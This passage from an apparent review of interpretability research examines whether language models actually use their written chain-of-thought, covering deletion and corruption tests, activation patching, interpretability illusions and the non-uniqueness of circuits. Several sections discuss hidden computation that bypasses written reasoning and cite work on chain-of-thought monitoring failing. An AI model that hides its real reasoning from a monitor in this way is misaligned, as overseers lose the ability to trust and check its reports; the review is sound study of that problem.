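necessity ≤ 1/k, therefore k ≤ 1/necessity = 1/0.001 = 1,000

This means there are at most 1,000 routes, but two independent sufficient routes are enough to make necessity exactly zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact. One route through the written reasoning and one through hidden computation would therefore explain GPT-5.4's result. The result would also make sense if the model ignored the written reasoning, and the deletion test can't distinguish between these explanations.

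The bound also fails in the other direction. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that MiniMax-M2.5, with a necessity of 37%, has about three routes to an answer. Three independent, sufficient routes would give a necessity of zero, so the 37% must come from steps that the answer depended on.

### Easy and hard tasks

If hidden computation is responsible for many of the surviving answers, the text should matter more when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found early signs of this. On seven of their eight tasks, written reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, models were more likely to give the same answer with and without written reasoning when the sum was easier or the model was larger.

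Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on a larger scale. They started with problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They then measured error propagation, meaning how often the model followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

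| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma, the order matches task difficulty, with accuracies of 87%, 75% and 58%. The distilled DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, fits the same pattern, since its error propagation rate was lowest on MMLU, where its accuracy was highest. But it propagated far fewer errors than Gemma on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard despite being less accurate on both, so training seems to matter as well as difficulty.

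The three sets differ in more than difficulty, so Jia and Mu also compared tasks with the same kind of corruption. When they changed numbers in Gemma's working, errors propagated in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Across 29 MMLU subjects with the same question format, the rate ranged from 7.5% to 53.7% and was generally higher in harder subjects. They consider this their cleanest evidence.

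In a statistical model of all the Gemma results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of corruption for 0.8%. Corruption type can matter more than these figures suggest. On the hard arithmetic problems, changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, while misleading statements did so in only 18.6%. The difference between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU may also be smaller than it appears in the table. In a random sample that two people checked by hand, the rates were 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K.

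A task can have many steps without each one affecting the answer. Basu and Chakraborty found that removing a sentence from Claude Opus's written reasoning changed 7% of its answers on short chains of arithmetic, 35% on reviews that mixed praise and criticism, and 3% on reviews with one clear cue. Claude's answers therefore depended more on the written steps when it weighed conflicting evidence than when it did a series of easy sums.

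Jia and Mu also tried to separate errors that the model silently bypassed from errors it openly corrected, which is close to separating idle steps from recomputed ones. The result depended heavily on the instructions they gave the AI model that sorted the cases. Under four versions of the instructions, the share classified as silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%.

Even a reliable split wouldn't settle the question. Jia and Mu say that making the model continue its own text, instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, prevents it from working the problem out again from the question. But the question is still in the prompt, and the model still has room to write, so it can replace a wrong number with the right one without comment. This would look like a silent bypass even though the model had recomputed the step. A low rate of error propagation therefore doesn't show that the original step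 was unused.

### Measuring the hidden route

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared what happens inside a model when it answers directly and when it answers after writing its reasoning. They split the activations at the answer position into interpretable features and found which ones were active in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the effect:

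Δp = p(answer with all features) − p(answer without the shared features)

The experiments covered five models with up to 9 billion parameters, using only questions where the two runs gave the same answer. Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability almost as much as removing the same number of the strongest features. Removing other active features at random had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B, on logic questions, the shared features accounted for 96% of the drop caused by removing every active feature. The effect was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers, such as layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

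A large Δp shows that direct and written answering depend on much of the same internal information just before the answer. Wang and colleagues treat it as evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. But Δp would also be large if the model ignored its text completely, because the activations at the answer position should then be nearly the same in both runs, and almost all the features would be shared. The test can't distinguish text the model ignored from text that was redundant, because it compares the features present just before the answer and not how the model produced them.

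Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measured how much of an input's influence bypasses the text. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's record. They chose cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing. The model first wrote its reasoning for a record with one detail missing, such as the patient's sex. The researchers found the earliest point in the text after which its provisional diagnosis no longer changed. They then added the missing detail to the record, kept the text up to that point and its activations as they were, and asked for the diagnosis:

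direct effect = p(diagnosis, detail added and reasoning held fixed) − p(diagnosis, detail missing)

total effect = p(diagnosis, detail present from the start) − p(diagnosis, detail missing)

The direct effect, which bypassed the reasoning, was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for a note that someone had raised a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. If including the patient's sex raised the probability of the diagnosis by 20 percentage points, about 1.4 of those points would come from the direct effect.

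The other 93% didn't necessarily pass through the words. Bürger and colleagues also froze the activations at the written words, and the patient's sex could have affected the diagnosis by changing the hidden computation in those activations while leaving every word the same. To separate the effect of the words from that of the activations, researchers could have the model reread exactly the same words with the patient's sex stated, so that only the activations can change.

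### Telling the three explanations apart

A combination of tests could distinguish an idle step from a redundant one and from one that the model recomputed. Suppose that a written step contains enough information for the answer. The three explanations then predict different results:

| Test | Step was idle | Step was one of several sufficient causes | Model used the step, then recomputed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
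| Delete the step | Right answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Delete the step and prevent recomputation | Right answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Measure the step's contribution in the undisturbed run | None | Positive | Positive |
| Keep the step and remove every other source | Usually wrong | Right answer | Right answer |

A model can recompute a step either in writing or silently, and preventing each requires a different method. Making the model answer immediately stops it from writing the step again. If the model keeps its original answer only when it can continue writing, this suggests that it recomputed the step in writing. To prevent silent recomputation, an experimenter would have to remove the step's influence while holding the other activations at their original values, as when measuring a direct effect. Freezing parts of the network in this way can distort the mechanism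 being measured.

The third test is the most important for separating idle steps from redundant ones. Researchers could trace how much information from the step reaches the answer in the original run, and record the step's effect on the logits in case the answer doesn't change. The fourth test is a weaker substitute, because a model may start to use an idle step once everything else is gone. Zhao and colleagues come closest to running this test by altering the earlier steps, but they leave the question in place, so hidden computation can still supply the answer.

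For closed models, outsiders can run only the tests that change the prompt or the text. One such test changes the question but keeps the written reasoning, so that the two lead to different answers. For example, the question could give a right triangle with legs of 6 and 8, whose perimeter is 24, while the text still works out 30 for the original triangle. An answer of 30 would show that the text can override the question, and 24 would show the reverse. Neither result would show that the model relied on only one of them when they agreed. The published deletion tests on frontier models such as GPT-5.4 therefore show that most single sentences can be removed on easy tasks without changing the answer, but not whether the model was using them.

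## Tests that change the mechanism they measure

Researchers can corrupt a written step to test whether a model used it, but the test works only if the model treats the corrupted step like a normal one. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found evidence that models may not do this. A model may rely on a step in an ordinary run but stop relying on it once an experimenter alters it.

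They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. The model may be able to do such sums without writing, which leaves open whether it uses what it writes. Its own solutions varied in format, so the researchers put 256 additions into one template:

| Step | Text for 111 + 435 |
| --- | --- |
| Breakdown | 111 + 435 = 111 + 400 + 30 + 5 |
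| First sum | 111 + 400 = 511 |
| Second sum | 511 + 30 = 541 |
| Third sum | 541 + 5 = 546 |
| First copy | the sum is 546 |
| Second copy | output only 546 |

### Altering one number

In the first experiment, Kang and colleagues altered one number and recorded the next result the model wrote. For example, if the second sum begins with 611 instead of 511, a model that depends on this number should write 641. Across the five steps after the breakdown, the model followed the alteration 39.3% of the time on average. At the first copy, where it only had to repeat the 546, it followed the alteration about half the time and otherwise wrote the original number.

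They conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had settled on the answer independently of its written reasoning. But the text still contained "541 + 5", so the model could have recovered the 546 from there. An experiment in the appendix shows how much such duplicates matter. The number 511 appears twice, as the result of the first sum and as the start of the second:

| Number altered | Second sum follows the alteration |
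| --- | --- |
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When both were altered, the model followed them every time, even though "111 + 400 = 611" is wrong and the question still gave the right numbers. Altering both copies of the sum also changed the user's answer 99.2% of the time, while altering only the last written copy never changed it. So the low rates for single alterations partly reflect a conflict between two copies, the problem Gao had raised about changing one number at a time.

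When the second 511 was altered to conflict with the first, the model usually continued as if the number were still 511. It used the altered number 21.1% of the time. This rose to 58.8% when "111 + 400" was also altered in both earlier lines, so those lines had some influence too. Kang and colleagues infer that the model often works the number out from the question.

The model also tended to assign some probability to both the original and the altered result, which suggests that both routes were active at once. But these probabilities come from altered runs, so the alteration itself may have activated the second route.

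### Letting the model continue

In the second experiment, the model could keep writing after the alteration. Two people labelled 60 continuations by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072:

| Category | What the model does | By hand | By Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Openly points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
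| Recovery | Adds an odd step that makes the error fit the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Reasons with the error, then gives the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, an alteration changed the start of the model's breakdown of 252 + 175 to "252 + 500". The model continued with "− 325" and reached the right answer, 427. The 325 is hard to explain unless the model was already using the 175 or the 427. Recovery and override are therefore good evidence of a route to the answer outside the written steps.

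When the model openly corrects an altered step, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have checked the altered sum and found it wrong, which would be real reasoning in the text. Or it may have already computed the final answer and corrected the step because it didn't lead there, in which case the correction helps to justify that answer. In both cases, the test shows how the model responds to an alteration, and the model may have used the original text differently.

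The percentages are also rough. The 60 hand-labelled cases came from altering 12 positions in each of only five additions. The researchers adjusted Claude's instructions until it agreed with 57 of the 60 labels, so this agreement isn't an independent check.

### Changing the number inside the network

The other two experiments test whether the alteration itself changes how the model works. They focus on the second sum, where the effect was clearest.

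In the third experiment, Kang and colleagues left the text unchanged and patched the activation at the second 511 with one from a normal run on another addition, such as 111 + 535, where the same position holds 611. Patches in layers 5 to 19 usually made the model write 641. With patches in earlier or later layers, it usually still wrote 541.

Late patches presumably fail because the model has already used the number. The researchers suggest that early ones fail because the first few layers compare the number with its surroundings and mark it as suspicious. A patch above those layers replaces the marked activation with an unmarked one. They got a similar pattern when they patched every layer up to a given one, which fits this account because the last patch would still remove the mark.

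Alternatively, by the middle layers, the activation from the other run may contain both the digits 611 and information from the earlier text, where the first sum was also 611. Patching it in might then resemble changing both copies of 511, which makes the model follow the change even without a mark.

### Freezing attention

The fourth experiment is the strongest. Kang and colleagues altered the second 511 in the text and controlled the model's attention patterns. They took the imposed patterns from 20 other additions:

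| Attention pattern | Model follows the altered number |
| --- | --- |
| Free to respond | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from normal runs | 73.3% |
| Frozen, from altered runs | 14.7% |

The test in the second row is close to a Halpern-Pearl test because it changes the number while keeping the flow of information close to normal. The result suggests that the written number usually determines the next one in ordinary runs, and that the model uses other sources when the number looks wrong. This is preemption, with the text as the active cause and the other sources as backups.

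The third row shows that freezing attention alone doesn't force the model to copy whatever is in the usual place. Normal patterns do force the heads to read the altered number, but this is the purpose of the test, since the heads also read from that position in normal runs.

A more serious problem is that freezing attention could damage the other routes. The model may need attention suited to the particular numbers to work out 541 from the question, but may be able to read the second 511 with a pattern borrowed from any addition. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that imposing attention patterns generally damages mechanisms. At the first copy, the model followed the alteration less often with either kind of frozen pattern than with free attention. One check would be to impose normal attention and blank out both copies of 511. If the model still wrote 541, freezing would have left another route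 intact.

The researchers also looked for the mark the third experiment had suggested. Subtracting a direction associated with backtracking, which they took to represent doubt, raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%. Subtracting random directions made no meaningful difference. But the average difference between altered and normal activations barely aligned with the doubt direction, so the model probably doesn't mark altered numbers that way. They call these results inconclusive.

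The evidence for a change of mechanism comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, doing one easy task. Kang and colleagues repeated only the first experiment on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which followed alterations more often. At most steps, it followed them either almost always or almost never. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same layer pattern at the first copy when given a different prompt. Even the "normal" text came from the template rather than from the model.

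If the finding holds more widely, the earlier corruption tests partly measure how well a model handles errors. A model that is good at catching mistakes would then appear to use its written reasoning less than it does.

### Using text that the model would write

Researchers can avoid suspicious text by letting the model write the alternative. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues generate many continuations from the same point and compare those that contain a given statement with those that don't. In decision-making tasks, hand-made edits had smaller and less stable effects than this resampling.

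The method also accounts for statements that the model writes again after the experimenter removes them. Macar and colleagues count how many resamples it takes to eliminate a statement's content, and only then measure the effect of its absence. Important planning statements were hard to eliminate but had large effects once they were gone, which a single deletion would not have revealed.

Resampling addresses cases where the model recomputes a step in writing, but silent recomputation can still hide the step's effect. Resampling would also be difficult to apply to the additions above, because a model that adds well will rarely write 611 on its own.

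### Waking a dormant pathway

Interventions can also make an unused part look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ does the work. h₁ contains the input but has no influence on the output, and h₂ could influence the output but is always 0. Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes the hidden units to

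h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

where h′ comes from another input. If the original input is 1 and the other is 5, this gives:

| Direction patched | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Patching along the last direction works as well as patching h₃, although the network never uses that pathway. The two inputs differ in h₁, and the patch transfers part of this difference to h₂, which then changes the output.

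Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name task. The S-inhibition heads tell the name movers which position to avoid, and the MLP in layer 8 lies between them without contributing much. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in a chosen way. They tried it in the MLP and in the residual stream, and then removed the part of each direction that the next step in the circuit ignores:

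| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that can't affect the output by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, so it probably carries the position signal. An MLP can have many false directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. The researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

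#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. Their main argument is that the genuine direction in the tiny network also fails the removal test. If we remove the part of h₃ that doesn't affect the output, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it then raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a change 20% as large as the original effect.

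However, this result depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 again. The false direction also gives 5 after trimming and rescaling, because this network has a single output and every trimmed direction lies along the same line. We therefore can't use this tiny network to tell whether the removal test works.

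Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% of changed answers in GPT-2 small as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that a logit measure can change a lot without any change in what the model does. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

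Patching the whole MLP is the most informative test here. It replaces the MLP's activations with ones the model actually produces on the other sentence, and the correct name's lead grows slightly. This is good evidence that the MLP doesn't carry the position signal in normal runs.

### Activations outside their usual range

The false direction works by producing a combination of activations that the network never produces itself. In the tiny network, h₂ is normally 0, but the patch sets it to 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that many common interventions move activations outside their normal distribution. This can happen even when every patched value comes from a real run. If normal activations fill a circle of radius r around zero, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0,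 r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the center.

They measured such shifts for DAS, for patching with the average difference between two groups, and for replacing activations with a reconstruction from learned features. They also note that some experiments, including ones by Lindsey and colleagues, multiply features by as much as 15.

A shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues give a small example of a harmful one, in which a network assigns an input to class A if its three hidden units add up to more than 0:

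| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First member of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second member of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Member of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same member of B, plus the average difference between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention changes the answer to A, as a researcher would hope, but only by activating unit 3, which is never active for a real member of A. An intervention can also seem harmless on the tested inputs but change the answer in another context.

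Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by training DAS to keep patched activations close to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, applying this constraint lightly didn't lower the method's accuracy. But the constraint reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell the two apart.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested ways to identify interventions that succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. It planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and these pathways were inactive on all the normal prompts. In a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", simple distance from normal activations was worse than guessing at identifying interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway. These interventions tended to produce activations closer to normal, perhaps because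 the planted pathways made a small push enough to change the answer.

DAS readily found the planted pathways. When these pathways were present during DAS's training and pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on this task depended mainly on the planted pathways. On a grammar task, the share ranged from almost none to about three-quarters. A method that searches for any direction with the desired effect can therefore select a pathway that the model never uses instead of one it uses.

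Liu and Chen had more success with a test that keeps later neurons within the range they have in normal runs with the same answer. If the decision an intervention produced then disappears, it depended on unusual activity. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this test. The clearest exception was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that excluded the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the grammar task failed.

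The low figure is consistent with Makelov and colleagues, who expected fewer false directions in the residual stream, where Liu and Chen intervened, than in an MLP. The test caught 80% to 94% of successes through planted pathways when those pathways pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

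## Whether one behaviour has one correct circuit

More than one circuit for the same behaviour can pass every test a researcher runs. This may be because the model really uses several pathways, or because the tests are too weak to tell a correct description from an incorrect one. These causes are distinct, but redundancy in a model easily makes the evidence ambiguous.

### Two copies of one input

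*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for testing many brain regions at once, it reported regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that interpretability has a harder problem, which no such correction would fix. The usual tests of circuits often can't single out one circuit. In statistical terms, the circuit is then not identifiable, meaning that the available kind of data can't determine a single answer.

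Its example is a network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some of the nodes and sets the others to 0. The table compares the network's output with what each circuit predicts:

| Test | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
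| X = 0, switch A on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, switch B on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, switch A off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, switch B off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most circuit evaluations include only the first two rows, where all three circuits fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it eliminates {A, B}, the only complete description, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Exchanging the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. But switching single nodes on and off rules out both {A} and {B}.

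The number of circuits that fit grows much faster than the number of pathways. With ten copies of X instead of two, any non-empty set of copies would pass the first two rows, which makes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 circuits.

Even the full table can't distinguish a redundant pathway from a dormant backup, because its entries would not change if B copied X only when A was 0.

Identifiability therefore depends on both the network and the questions researchers ask. Adding questions can shrink the set of circuits that fit but never enlarge it. We know which questions to add in this example, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding them for a large model is an open problem.

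### Counting every explanation in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its units as simple logic gates consistent with their activations.

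They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different ways of building XOR from simpler gates. For each, they searched for places in the network that responded to activation swaps exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 placements.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

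These counts are weak evidence of how many pathways a network has, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one unimportant connection, as {A} and {A, B} do above. The result with two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because both passed the activation-swap test, which is stricter than matching the output. Méloux and colleagues point out that this test doesn't require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and they suggest adding that requirement.

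### Nearly separate circuits for the name task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 small that do the same name task. (This is a different team from the one that sorted connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They searched the model's roughly 32,500 connections for small sets that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

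The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name higher every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two sets combined. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The overlap in whole components was 64%, so the two circuits use many of the same heads and MLP layers but connect them differently. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 929 connections and had just 11 in common.

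Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the ordinary model, unlike backups, which become active only after damage. Their removal test counts against this. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. If the second circuit had been a working alternative, the model should have kept answering correctly. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

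The smallest circuit they report has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. It gives the right name the higher logit 86.7% of the time. In the intact model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which attends to "Mary" and lowers her logit. The small circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head probably attends to all positions equally. "John" occurs twice, so the head would lower his logit more than hers. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the circuit produces the answer by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

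The researchers also argue that the three connections aren't essential. A search over all the prompts couldn't reach 80% accuracy without them. When they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found good circuits that avoided all three. But the split makes the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by always outputting the first name.

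The overlap also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to score the right name above the wrong one, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. The stricter requirement ruled out many of the alternative circuits, as the extra rows do in the two-copy example.

#### The theorem

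Chen and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem, which makes four assumptions:

1. The contributions of the model's parts add up in the residual stream, with no rescaling.
2. On the task's prompts, the logits change approximately linearly as parts are added or removed.
3. The full model's preferred token leads by at least γ, and running a circuit alone moves each logit by at most δ, where δ is less than γ/2.
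4. Two sets of parts with little overlap make nearly the same total contribution to the logits.

Both sets then give the same answers as the full model. For example, if the preferred token leads by 4 and no logit moves by more than 1.5, it still leads by at least 1.

The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the last two assumptions. The proof uses a counting argument for the fourth. It divides the possible total contributions into small cells, so if there are more sets than cells, two sets must share a cell. But this shows only that the two sets' total contributions are close to each other. Both could still be far from the full model and fail at the task.

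The argument also doesn't apply to a realistic test, because there are too few sets. In the proof, a model of GPT-2 small's size has 156 removable parts, which form at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ sets of any one size. Two logits on each of 100 prompts require at least 2²⁰⁰ cells, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The theorem describes conditions under which rival circuits would exist, but experiments have to determine whether a trained model meets them.

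### Different connections, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different connections do different things. They gave five Pythia models sequences of random words in which a run of five words occurred twice. After the second run, the model had to repeat the word that had followed the first. The researchers kept this rule the same but drew the words from four frequency bands, from less common to very common, plus a mixed set. They ran three searches for each of the five conditions in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

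In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits from different bands by 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, and very little came from the words.

Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits were not specialized for that band either. When the researchers added them to the connections common to all five conditions, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band they came from. Circuits that shared as little as 21% of their connections also did equally well on each other's test sequences. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement found similarly broad transfer.

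To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to recall a word from a memorized table. In six of the networks, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. The connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

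Another of their tests is less convincing. They swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and the answer nearly always followed the swapped activation in all but the smallest model. But they report this result for the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in every model. By then the activation may already contain the finished answer, in which case the swap would work even if the two bands used different routes.

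The transfer results don't show that there is only one pathway, because if a model had two redundant copying pathways, a circuit through either one would work on every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches might return different circuits: the search is unstable, several small circuits fit equally well, or the model contains redundant pathways. They note that only ablating several circuits together would give specific evidence of redundant pathways.

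### Circuits that fail on different prompts

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would give the same explanation. He combined published choices of search method, ablation, metric and circuit size into 15,840 settings for the name task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%.

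Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and its dominant layers. Two settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches find real information, but not reliably enough for two analysts to agree.

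Of the two most common statements, one attributed the task to early layers and the other to late layers. Mahale regards this as a contradiction, but both may be partial descriptions. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced runs from early heads that detect the repeated name to late heads that write the answer, and different settings could favor the early heads or the late ones.

Mahale also compared which prompts each pair of circuits got right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015:

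κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that two circuits agree only as often as expected by chance, given their separate accuracies. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

But many of these circuits barely perform the task. A third of them had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. Two circuits that give random answers will have a κ near 0 whatever the full model does. More than half of the 7,561 circuits came from a metric that scores a circuit by how much removing it harms performance, so they could score well without being able to perform the task on their own.

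κ is also a poor guide for circuits that are nearly always right. Suppose that two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and fail on different ones. They agree on 90 prompts, and chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so κ is about −0.05. This shows that their errors are unrelated, but it doesn't tell us whether they find the right name in different ways.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

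The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed. Yavuz gave three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two-hop questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first hop alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases the model then ranked the answer to the first hop (here "Simba") above the right answer to the full question ("Scar").

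Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer's logit exceeded the bridge's by less than 4, and for 4 of 13 where the gap was larger. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the data.

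Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern, since the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose that patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2.2, patching five neurons is enough to erase it, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4.2, it takes nine, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The model could be working the same way in both cases.

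These subsets aren't evidence of redundant pathways to "Scar" either. They show only that there are several ways to change the answer. As in the Dallas swap, a patch that adds support for a competing answer can override the original answer however many pathways support it.

Yavuz also found that two kinds of ablation can give very different results for the same neurons. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly constant. The model depends on these neurons being active, but there is no sign that they carry information about the particular city. Whether they belong in the circuit depends on whether it is meant to include everything the model uses to answer or only the parts that carry information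 about the city.

### One process and many descriptions

The studies of trained models agree that searches don't settle on one set of parts. Whether the different sets do the same thing is less clear, and the studies tested this in different ways:

| Study | Task and unit | What varied | Test of the alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Name task, connections | Random start and a penalty for overlap | Does each do the task alone? |
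| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Copying, connections | Word frequency and repeated searches | Does each work on the others' inputs? |
| Mahale | Name task, connections | The analyst's choices | Do they succeed on the same prompts? |
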